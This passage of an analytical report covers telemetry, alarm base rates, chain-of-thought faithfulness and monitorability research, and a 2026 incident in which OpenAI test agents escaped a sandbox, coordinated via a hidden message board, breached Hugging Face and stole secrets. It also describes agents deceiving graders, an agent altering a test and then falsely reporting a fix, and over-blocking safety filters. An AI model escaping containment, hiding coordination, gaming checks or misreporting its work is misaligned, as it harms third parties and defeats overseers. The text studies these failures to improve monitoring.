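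A faster connection could have made the messages' timing more useful, but it could not have delivered the stall warnings, because the maintenance computer never recorded them. Some messages already arrived only five or six seconds apart, far more often than hourly transfers would.

The messages arrived quickly, but the response was slow. At 5:17, three hours after the crash, an officer at Air France's maintenance centre told a colleague that the messages pointed to the Pitot probes and that similar cases had occurred in storms. This was a good reading of the messages, but the first search aircraft did not take off until 11:04, nearly nine hours after the crash.

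According to BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), the information available before the recorders were found gave no hope of fully understanding the accident. It was still enough for several safety recommendations. The messages identified a weak component but did not explain the accident, which is a fair measure of what partial telemetry can do.

The data recorder stored the speeds on the left-hand display and the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying. BEA reconstructed the missing speed from the recordings, the maintenance messages and the memory of two flight computers. This produced two possible histories of how ice had blocked the probe on that side, and nothing showed which was more likely. BEA also described ice as only the likely cause of the wrong speeds. The recorders contained the effects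 of a blocked probe, but no sensor measured the ice.

A complete recording of what people say can still omit what influenced them, and this limit matters for AI agents too. In the cockpit sound recording, a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither pilot mentioned it. The recording cannot show whether they failed to notice it or noticed it and did not believe it. Both are plausible. BEA cites research in which people with a heavy workload ignored alarms, and other crews in similar situations had noticed a stall warning but often thought it inconsistent with everything else.

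### What an AI agent's records can settle

The rank test works only if the rules are known and the state is small enough to analyse. A language model works with an enormous number of internal values, and its developer can read every one but usually can't say what they mean. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how much an agent's log reveals about its internal activity, and the answer depends on which record they use.

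An agent can leave three records of its activity. The software around the model writes the *action log*, which lists the agent's tool calls and their results. The model writes the other two, which are its *chain of thought* and the agent's *own account*, the message telling the user what the agent did and why.

Suppose an agent is asked to repair a program that fails a test, and it reports that it fixed the error and the test now passes. The action log may show that it changed the test and never touched the program. An operator should therefore check an agent's statements about its actions against a record the agent did not write, such as the action log or the history of file changes. These records cannot show why the agent changed the test, and the only text about its reasons comes from the agent itself. It may have misunderstood the task, judged the test to be faulty or looked for the easiest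 way to get a pass, and the edit would look the same in each case.

Many operators do not receive that text in full. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the computation inside the model, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that the user sees. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions. For example, a summary may leave out doubts and self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An operator who gets only summaries cannot recover the missing information by getting them more often.

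Li and colleagues also separate two properties that people often confuse. A step in a chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the internal computation that produced the output. A behaviour is *monitorable* if a monitor can detect it from the model's text more accurately than a simple baseline can, on cases not used to set up the monitor. Monitorability resembles functional observability in that it concerns one quantity instead of the whole state. A monitor can detect data theft without a full explanation of the model's computation, as long as the text differs noticeably when the agent is stealing data.

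### Does the chain of thought show what drove an answer?

Researchers cannot look up a model's true reasons, so they often plant one. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tests a model by asking it a question, then asking again with a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

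Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 with six types of hint, and other teams have used many variants. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reviews this research and reports that models often fail to mention what drove their answers. Models trained to reason at length seem to do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but it used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

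Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

These two figures show how much an auditor can infer when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. Suppose that the model used a hint in half of all runs, and that it never mentions a hint it did not use. For harmful hints, the lack of a mention lowers the probability that the model used one from 50% to about 5%. For helpful hints, it lowers the probability only to about 49.5%, so it is hardly any evidence. An auditor of a real incident usually won't know which case is closer to their own.

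Researchers can also change the chain of thought itself, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer regardless, it probably did not rely on the text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that in early experiments using this method on Anthropic's Claude models, larger and more capable models seemed to be less faithful, and models varied widely in how much they relied on their own reasoning.

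A third method tests whether the text helps someone predict the model's answers. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor sees the model's answer and chain of thought for one question, then predicts its answer to a slightly different question. The faithfulness score is based on how much more accurate the predictor is with the chain of thought than without it. For example, if a loan-assessing model writes that it refused an applicant because of low income, a reader should expect it to accept the same applicant with a higher income. This method doesn't require a planted hint, but it depends on the model being consistent, because nobody can predict answers that vary at random.

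Researchers can sometimes look inside the model. Anthropic traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer suggested to it. As *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* points out, the fabrication was visible in the map of the model's computation but not in its text. An auditor with only the log would have had no reason to suspect it.

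### Can a monitor use it?

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still give away the behaviour that an operator worries about. Korbak and colleagues made monitorability a safety property in its own right in 2025, and Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published the most extensive set of tests for it in the same year. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of these tests, describes three kinds:

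- *Intervention* tests change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the model.
- *Process* tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps that the task requires.
- *Outcome-property* tests check whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response, such as whether it is harmful.

In each test, the monitor is a separate model that receives the reasoning but not the final answer. One common score is the geometric mean of the share of positive cases that the monitor flags and the share of negative cases that it does not flag. If it flags 80% of the positive cases and leaves 95% of the negative ones unflagged, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.87. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it leaves no negative case unflagged.

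Guan and colleagues found leading reasoning models fairly monitorable across these tests, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the tests on two related models and found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought on every test. The comparison had no results for outcome properties because DiffusionGemma did not misbehave on the one dataset available.

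*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains a weakness of intervention tests. A model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint. In that case, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is accurate, but a simple score still counts it as a failure of monitoring.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Suppose a model passes a task in 40% of runs without a hint and 80% with one. At least half of its successes with the hint must then be due to it. A monitor that attributes 40% of these successes to the hint scores 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. A monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get the maximum score of 1, so readers also need a count of false alarms to interpret the score.

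The two case studies by Li and colleagues show why faithfulness and monitorability need separate tests. In one, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The team first used simple classifiers, which could tell from the model's internal values whether it had performed a given step of its stated reasoning, such as identifying a vulnerability. But the model was rereading that reasoning at the time, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. This result alone didn't show that the reasoning had produced the answer.

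The team then suppressed the internal pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when the team suppressed random patterns. This is some, though not strong, evidence that the stated step influenced the answer (p = 0.051).

A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although the jury saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, it agreed exactly with the human label in only 42% of cases. Always answering "correct" would have reached 53%. Across three different models' analyses, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

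In one case, the model's output included the false claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The program reserves enough, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it stop at the same null character. All three jurors accepted the claim. They had enough information to reject it, since an independent human expert did so with the same information. Across all the analyses, the expert's labels agreed moderately with those of the original human reviewer, while the jury's agreed only slightly with either.

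The other study produced the opposite result. The team added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, and in a small set of cases a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. However, a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the chain of thought may have contributed nothing. Seven analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers. The study left it unclear whether the reasoning the monitor read was faithful.

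Operators can run a similar check on their own monitors by giving one copy only the actions, another only the chain of thought, and a third everything. *Looped Language Models* makes this three-way comparison. If the copy given only the actions detects as much as the others, storing the reasoning, which may contain private data, does little to improve detection.

### How far to rely on it

The best argument for using the chain of thought is that a model often needs it. On a hard problem, the model writes down intermediate results and works from them, so the text is part of the computation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reviews research that supports this, with answers depending more on the written reasoning when problems require more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. Agents also have the most opportunity to do serious harm on long,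 difficult tasks.

*Implicit-Influence Settings* cites 2026 research finding that reasoning models also struggle to control their chains of thought when told to follow restrictions. This makes it less likely that the text is merely for show. Even an incomplete record can be useful. If an agent writes that it will alter a test to get a pass, an investigator knows which files to examine. With hourly batches, the investigator gets this lead late but intact, as long as the agent's software stored the text.

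The argument against relying on a model's written reasoning is that the most important omissions leave no trace. The loan-assessing model might be influenced by an applicant's name without writing about names, because such a simple decision requires little written reasoning. A model's score on tests with planted hints also may not hold for the influences it meets at work, or for the next version of the same model. *Lie to Me* notes that monitorability varies sharply between model families, so an operator who changes supplier may have to test the monitor again.

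Operators can't simply look up how faithful their model's chain of thought is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include them in its safety framework reports. Outside researchers can still run tests that allow models to be compared, as Mayne and colleagues showed when they evaluated 18 leading models.

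On this evidence, a chain of thought is much more useful for starting an investigation than for closing one. An incriminating passage justifies a closer look at the agent's actions, but an innocent passage should not clear an agent whose actions look wrong. The absence of a stated motive can be almost worthless as evidence, and a fabricated reason can look the same as a real one.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who draws a conclusion from a chain of thought should state their claim, their level of access, and which steps in the argument they tested and which they assumed. For the agent that changed the test, an auditor could write that the action log shows the edit and that, just before it, the agent described the test as too strict in its raw chain of thought. The auditor would then list the agent's reason for the change as an assumption.

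## Why an alarm is hard to read

When an automatic check raises an alarm, a person has to decide what it means. Even if the check is very accurate, most of its alarms can come from machines with nothing wrong.

An *anomaly* is behaviour that differs from what is normal for a machine. Many anomalies are harmless, such as a robot that waits ten minutes for a lift. A real anomaly, in the sense that matters to an operator, calls for a response. Three numbers describe how well a detector finds these:

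- *Sensitivity*, which researchers also call recall, is the share of real anomalies that set off an alarm.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of normal records that set off an alarm.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real.

A false alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of normal records set off an alarm. People often confuse this with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher.

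### 241 alarms and one anomaly

A company has 1,000 robots, and each sends a file every hour, which makes 24,000 files a day. On one day, a single file contains a real anomaly. The detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%:

real alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 23,999 × 0.01 ≈ 240

precision = 0.99 / 240.98 ≈ 0.4%

The detector raises about 241 alarms, and one of them is real. If a person needs 7 minutes to understand each alarm, reading them all takes 28 hours, which is a full day's work for three or four people.

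The *base rate* is how common real anomalies are before anyone looks at an alarm, which here is 1 in 24,000. Most people who hear that a detector is "99% accurate" ignore the base rate and assume that an alarm is probably real. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this problem to computer security. With base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false alarm rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives:

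precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Axelsson's example is a small network with a few dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each of which affects ten records, so *p* is 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Precision falls to 58% if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, and to about 2% if it catches them all but its false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000.

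Likewise, raising the sensitivity of the robots' detector from 99% to 100% would hardly change its precision, but cutting its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 4%. Buyers should also ask what a supplier counts as a record. The 1,000 robots write 86.4 million lines a day, so a detector that judged each line separately, with the same 1% false alarm rate, would raise 864,000 false alarms a day.

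The absence of an alarm is much easier to interpret. Only about 1 in 2.4 million files without an alarm contains a real anomaly. This rate is low mostly because anomalies are rare. It also depends on the detector's sensitivity, which was measured on known kinds of anomaly, so a new kind may not trigger an alarm.

False alarms also change how people treat real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on computer security staff and turned to research on power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. More than 99% of the robot operator's alarms are false. Axelsson also mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

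### How to raise precision

An operator can run a second check on every file that sets off the first. If the second check is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it passes on 0.98 real alarms and 2.4 false ones, and precision rises from 0.4% to 29%. Independence is hard to achieve. For example, two checks that both use the robot's estimated position will both go wrong when that estimate is wrong.

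Watching riskier machines more closely also helps, because it raises the base rate. If 1 in 100 files from a group of robots contained a real anomaly, the original detector would have a precision of 50% for that group. An operator may therefore need to respond immediately to an alarm from a high-risk machine but can queue the same alarm if it comes from a low-risk one.

The operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond, because acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Waiting adds to the detection delay, and statisticians can calculate by how much for some kinds of anomaly.

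### Adding up weak evidence

The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, detects a lasting change that is too small to identify from a single reading. Suppose a robot's motor normally averages 40 °C, with a standard deviation (the usual size of its random variation) of 2 °C. A worn bearing raises the average to 42 °C. A single reading of 42 °C does not justify an alarm, because a healthy motor is at least that warm about one hour in six.

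The robot sends one temperature reading an hour, and the test processes it in four steps:

1. Convert the reading into standard deviations above normal. A reading of 43 °C becomes 1.5.
2. Subtract half the shift that the test is looking for. The shift is one standard deviation, so 1.5 becomes a score of 1.0.
3. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

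The score in the second step is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the reading is with a worn bearing, divided by how likely it is with a healthy one. Adding the scores combines the evidence from all the readings. In this example, the bearing wears out just before hour 3:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (°C) | 42 | 38 | 43 | 41 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 43 |
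| Score | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A healthy motor's scores average −0.5, so without the reset, a few healthy months would push the total so far below zero that a new fault would take months to bring it back up.

The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. A threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, ensures an average of at least 1,000 hours between them. With a worn bearing, the total rises by 0.5 an hour on average, so it takes about 6.9/0.5 ≈ 14 hours to get there. The general approximation is:

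delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per sample

Both times in the formula are in samples. The information per sample is the average score after the change, which is *d*²/2 for a shift of *d* standard deviations. A shift three times as large therefore takes a ninth of the time to detect.

Fourteen hours is slow, but a fixed limit on single readings would take 55 hours on average to detect the worn bearing. The limit would have to be about 46.2 °C to produce only one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

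If the robot records the temperature every minute, 1,000 hours contain 60,000 readings. The delay becomes (ln 60,000)/0.5 = 22 readings, which take 22 minutes. The wait for the hourly transfer adds to this delay, unless the robot runs the test itself and sends a message when the total reaches the threshold.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. With hourly readings and one false alarm per robot per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots produces 24 false alarms a day. Cutting this to one a day requires each robot's test to average 24,000 hours between false alarms, which raises the delay only from 14 hours to 20.

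These figures assume that the operator knows the motor's normal average and variation and the size of the shift, that the variation follows a bell curve, and that the shift is sudden and permanent. A five-minute shift would add only about 2.5 to the minute-by-minute total, and the test would probably miss it. The formula also sets a higher threshold than the false alarm target requires. For the hourly readings, a threshold of about 5.1 would still meet the target and would cut the delay to between 10 and 11 hours.

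The least realistic assumption is that the readings are independent. A motor that is slightly too warm now will still be slightly too warm in a minute, so the second reading adds little information. If 90% of each minute's deviation carries over to the next, detecting the shift takes about 7 hours instead of 22 minutes. An operator who keeps the old threshold will also get far more false alarms than planned, because the test counts one warm spell many times.

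The 14-hour figure also assumes that the hourly number is a single reading. If the machine instead sends the average of its minute readings, and those readings are independent, the hourly number varies much less, and a 2 °C shift equals 7.7 of its standard deviations. The average for the first full hour after the change would then almost certainly reveal the fault. Averages are very good for detecting lasting events, though they hide brief ones, and they take no more bandwidth to send than single readings.

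### What detectors achieve on real telemetry

A real machine can have more than one kind of fault, and its averages aren't known in advance. The European Space Agency has published spacecraft telemetry in which experts marked the anomalies, and researchers use it to compare detectors. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that learns without these labels. The detector trains on one month of data, looks for anomalies in the next, and then trains again.

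For Mission 1, the detector uses a neural network to reproduce each stretch of telemetry and treats those it reproduces badly as suspicious. For Mission 2, whose data fall into more distinct groups, the detector looks for readings that lie far from their neighbours. It adjusts its alarm threshold every month, based on the most extreme 2% of scores.

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, by event | 85% | 72% |
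| Sensitivity, by event | 41% | 62% |
| Share of normal readings flagged | 2.3% | 19.9% |

On Mission 1, most alarms were correct, but the detector missed 59% of the events. Alcarria and colleagues consider this caution desirable because each alarm takes up engineers' time. On Mission 2, the detector flagged a fifth of all normal readings and still had a precision of 72%. This is possible because precision is calculated per event, so an alarm that lasts for days counts once. The detector also merges alarms less than six hours apart, as satellite operators recommend. An engineer would see a manageable number of alarms, but some of them would cover long stretches of normal operation.

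The test was easier than real operation in two respects. First, the team put the readings onto a regular grid, one every 30 seconds for Mission 1. Short anomalies could fall between grid points, just as they can fall between snapshots, so the team copied a reading from each anomaly onto the grid using the experts' labels, which a working operator would not have. Second, the team chose a method for each mission after looking at the statistics of the whole mission, which an operator in the second month could not do. The team suggests starting with a general detector and choosing a method for the mission later.

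Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, compared five other detectors on the same spacecraft data. With all of Mission 1's channels, the best had a precision of 83% and a sensitivity of 63%, but it had to be trained on labelled anomalies. A detector trained without labels had a sensitivity of 46% and a precision of 0.7%, or roughly 144 false alarms for each real one. The team had set this detector's threshold so that only 1 in 1,000 readings in a trial period exceeded it.

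The gap between those two detectors may be smaller than it looks, because the accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues report for the better one is consistent with counting single readings rather than events. Still, 0.7% is close to the 0.4% from the robot example, so the base-rate problem isn't limited to invented examples.

### OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

The outcome depends on what people do with a real alarm, as well as on the detector's precision and sensitivity. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and went looking for the solutions.

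OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier signals, many of which concerned Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents had started leaving notes for one another there in May.

| Date | Signal | What staff understood | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not reported | Not reported |
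| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a failure of Artifactory | Artifactory had an unauthorised user and changes that pointed to administrator-level control | Took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
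| 11–13 July (intrusion) | No alert reported | – | – |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory | The activity came from ExploitGym, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The agents had probably caused the Hugging Face intrusion | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |

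Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different failures. On 27 June, staff received the alert, investigated it and identified both its source and the message board. In hindsight, the failure that day was the decision to let the run continue, rather than a missed warning.

OpenAI does not explain that decision. One plausible reason is that the link to ExploitGym seemed to explain the alert, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. But tracing an alert to its source doesn't show that the activity behind it is harmless, because the agents were allowed to attack their assigned targets but not the network around them.

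On 5 July, staff understood the alert and acted on it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though responders had found it eight days earlier. The repairs dealt with the weakness the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

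The intrusion followed three days later. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Agents had been posting Hugging Face credentials on a message board inside OpenAI's systems since 10 July, and OpenAI had the records, but no one had connected them with the news.

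The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents did some of their most serious damage inside OpenAI. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and at 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying server. Stopping the runs within an hour of the alert would have prevented both.

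This activity was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI found the link only because its agents did something else that set off an alarm. The final step on 20 July also required records from both companies. OpenAI's staff had found the credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

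Faster telemetry would have changed little here, because the intrusion came more than six weeks after the first observation in May and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It does not report how many other alerts the same staff were handling, a number that would help outsiders judge how easy these were to overlook.

### How Hugging Face noticed

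Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, uses language models to separate real signals from routine ones in its security telemetry, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The correlation between several signals exposed the attack. As in the second check on the robots' files, signals that are weak on their own become convincing together, provided they don't share a harmless cause.

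The attackers moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week. It does not say when the first signal appeared or how long a person took to respond, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time the change would have saved. The change at least addresses the delay between a signal and the response, which a better detector would not.

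To investigate the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They finished in hours, when the company would normally expect the work to take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, so the models' safety filters raised false alarms about the investigators and blocked their requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and advises other companies to have such a model ready in advance.

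### Two 30-minute targets

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two time limits the company set itself after the incident, along with a new monitoring system. Simple classifiers first check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events.

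The first target is to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity, however long ago that activity occurred. If an agent misbehaves at 12:00 and the system detects it at 15:00, an alert at 15:30 meets the target. It's unclear whether "surfaces" refers to the first classifier's flag or to the last investigator's conclusion, which could come much later.

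The second target applies to the most severe alerts, which indicate a likely violation of a critical security boundary. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The 30 minutes appear to start when the page is sent. In the worst case, the two limits together allow an hour between the system detecting a severe violation and the pause, in addition to the time detection takes.

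On 19 July, even if stopping the agents had taken the full hour after the 12:03 alert, they would have stopped by 13:03, well before they read the secrets. The runs actually continued for another four and a half hours.

The second target also changes what staff have to prove. On 27 June, the run continued although the alert was genuine. Under the new rule, the run pauses if a severe alert is genuine or if staff cannot explain it in time. The rule would not have required a pause if the system had classed the network scan as less than severe, so the classification may matter more than either time limit.

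Pausing by default interrupts many harmless runs if false alarms are common. If the system raises 20 severe false alarms a day and staff can rule out 18 of them within half an hour, they would still have to pause two harmless runs every day, and they would be under pressure to relax the rule. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing costs of the runs it covers, but neither OpenAI nor the incident report gives a false alarm rate.

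OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model used inside the company that worked on its own for long periods and sometimes tried to get around its restrictions. In some cases each step looked acceptable but the sequence was a problem. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run. Like CUSUM, this monitor can react to evidence that builds up over many steps, but it relies on a model's judgement rather than a formula with a known false alarm rate.

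This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. False alarms were evidently common enough to be a nuisance, but the post doesn't give a rate. Letting the user decide is quick, but the user wants the task finished and may dismiss alarms too readily.

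OpenAI had long monitored its internal coding agents and says they received more attention than research runs such as the ExploitGym tests. The new monitoring is compulsory for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI eventually aims to cover every run in which a model has tools.

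### Would the new monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Readers can check this timing against the incident report's list of events. The earliest confirmed breach was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first gave the agents confidential data.

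| What the agents did | Time (UTC) | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from the rebuilt Artifactory | 8 July, 00:06 | 77 |
| Started a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 61 |
| Ran their own code on another company's platform | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 |
| Shared Hugging Face credentials with one another | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 |

The claim is true if the monitor would have reacted to any of the first three events, even if the notification took another 30 minutes, but false if it would have reacted only when the agents shared the credentials. OpenAI does not specify which event it means by the "initial relevant activity". An alert about the first event would have come three days ahead, so the monitor could have reacted much later and still given "more than a day" of warning.

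Other evidence also suggests that the monitor would have reacted. Agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated graders, so there was probably plenty for the monitor to detect. OpenAI also tested a different safeguard, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, on some of the runs involved in the incident. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

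The claim is weaker because OpenAI made it after the fact. The company expanded its monitoring in response to this incident and used hindsight to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. A monitor should do well on the case that shaped it, so that result shows little about how it would do on the next one. OpenAI also does not describe how it tested the claim. In its July post, it warned about a related kind of test, in which it replays old situations with new safeguards, because the model may behave differently the second time and the reconstruction is imperfect.

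An earlier alert would not necessarily have prevented anything either. OpenAI's staff had received alerts 14 and 6 days before the intrusion. An alert on 8 July would have helped only if staff had recognised its importance and stopped the runs, which is the purpose of the second 30-minute target.

A monitor that paged staff about every run would also have given more than a day's warning, but staff would soon have ignored it. To show that the page would have been useful, OpenAI would have to run the current monitor on all its test runs from June and July, including the harmless ones, and publish how many pages it sent. If there were 24,000 harmless runs and the monitor paged staff about 1% of them, staff would receive 240 false pages and, at half an hour each, spend 120 hours ruling them out.

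## What a missing transfer means

The inspection robot's 15:00 file has not arrived. A missing file is still evidence, because some explanations make it more likely than others. The main ones are these:

| Cause of the silence | Example | Sign that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is off | Flat battery, crashed software | Low battery or fault codes in the last file |
| The link is down | Broken wireless access point | Other machines on the same network are silent too |
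| The collector has failed | Full disk, expired password | Machines at every site fall silent at once |
| There is nothing to report | A machine that sends only when something happens | Similar quiet periods in the past |
| The machine is gone | Theft, destruction, departure | Neighbouring machines still report |

These causes can overlap. A robot that leaves its building soon moves out of range of the building's wireless network and loses its connection. At the central monitor, this looks the same as a network fault that occurs while the robot is at its charger.

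### How likely is a departure?

Suppose that the link fails in one transfer out of 200, that the robot departs once in 100,000 hours, and that a departure always silences it. Leaving the other causes aside, the probability of a departure after one missed transfer is:

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.005) ≈ 0.2%

Counting events across a fleet gives the same answer. A fleet of 1,000 such robots misses 120 transfers a day and has a departure about every four days. That is about 480 missed transfers per departure, so roughly one missed transfer in 500 comes from a departure.

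If the 16:00 file is missing as well, the answer depends on how long link failures last. If each transfer fails independently of the one before, two failures in a row have a probability of 0.005 × 0.005, and a departure becomes a serious possibility:

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 29%

But an access point that is broken at 15:00 is often still broken at 16:00. If half of all failures last into the next hour, the second missing file adds very little:

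0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%

The two results differ by a factor of about 70, although the operator has seen the same thing in both cases. If half of the remaining failures also last through each further hour, a departure becomes more likely than not only after ten missing files in a row. An operator should therefore check how often one missed transfer has followed another in the past, instead of assuming that misses are independent.

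Checking whether other robots are still reporting can be more informative than waiting another hour, and the operator can do it at 15:01. If nine out of ten link failures affect every robot on the floor, and the other robots are still reporting, only a tenth of link failures could explain the missed transfer. The probability of a departure after a single missed transfer then rises from 0.2% to 2%.

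Even a 0.2% probability can justify a check if the effort and expense of checking are less than 1/500 of the harm it could prevent. Looking at a door camera probably passes this test, but sending out a search party may not.

The calculation treats departures and link failures as independent. But a thief who knows that the network restarts every Sunday at 15:00 can take the robot then, when a missing file won't raise concern. The calculation also assumes that a robot always stops sending files when it leaves the building, which may be wrong. A robot with a mobile data connection could keep sending them on time.

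### Heartbeats, sequence numbers and late files

A heartbeat every minute removes one explanation from the table, because silence can then no longer mean that there was nothing to report.

The operator has to decide how many missed heartbeats justify an alarm. A fleet of 1,000 robots sends 1.44 million heartbeats a day. If one in 100 is lost at random, sounding an alarm after every miss would produce 14,400 false alarms a day. Waiting for three misses in a row would reduce that to one or two, but would delay real alarms by a few minutes. But losses also come in groups, and a robot that spends four minutes in a lift may miss four heartbeats and set off a false alarm.

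A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it still works. If a separate program sends the heartbeats, they can continue after the navigation software has crashed or the log has stopped growing. If each heartbeat included the number of the latest log line, the monitor could at least detect a stalled log.

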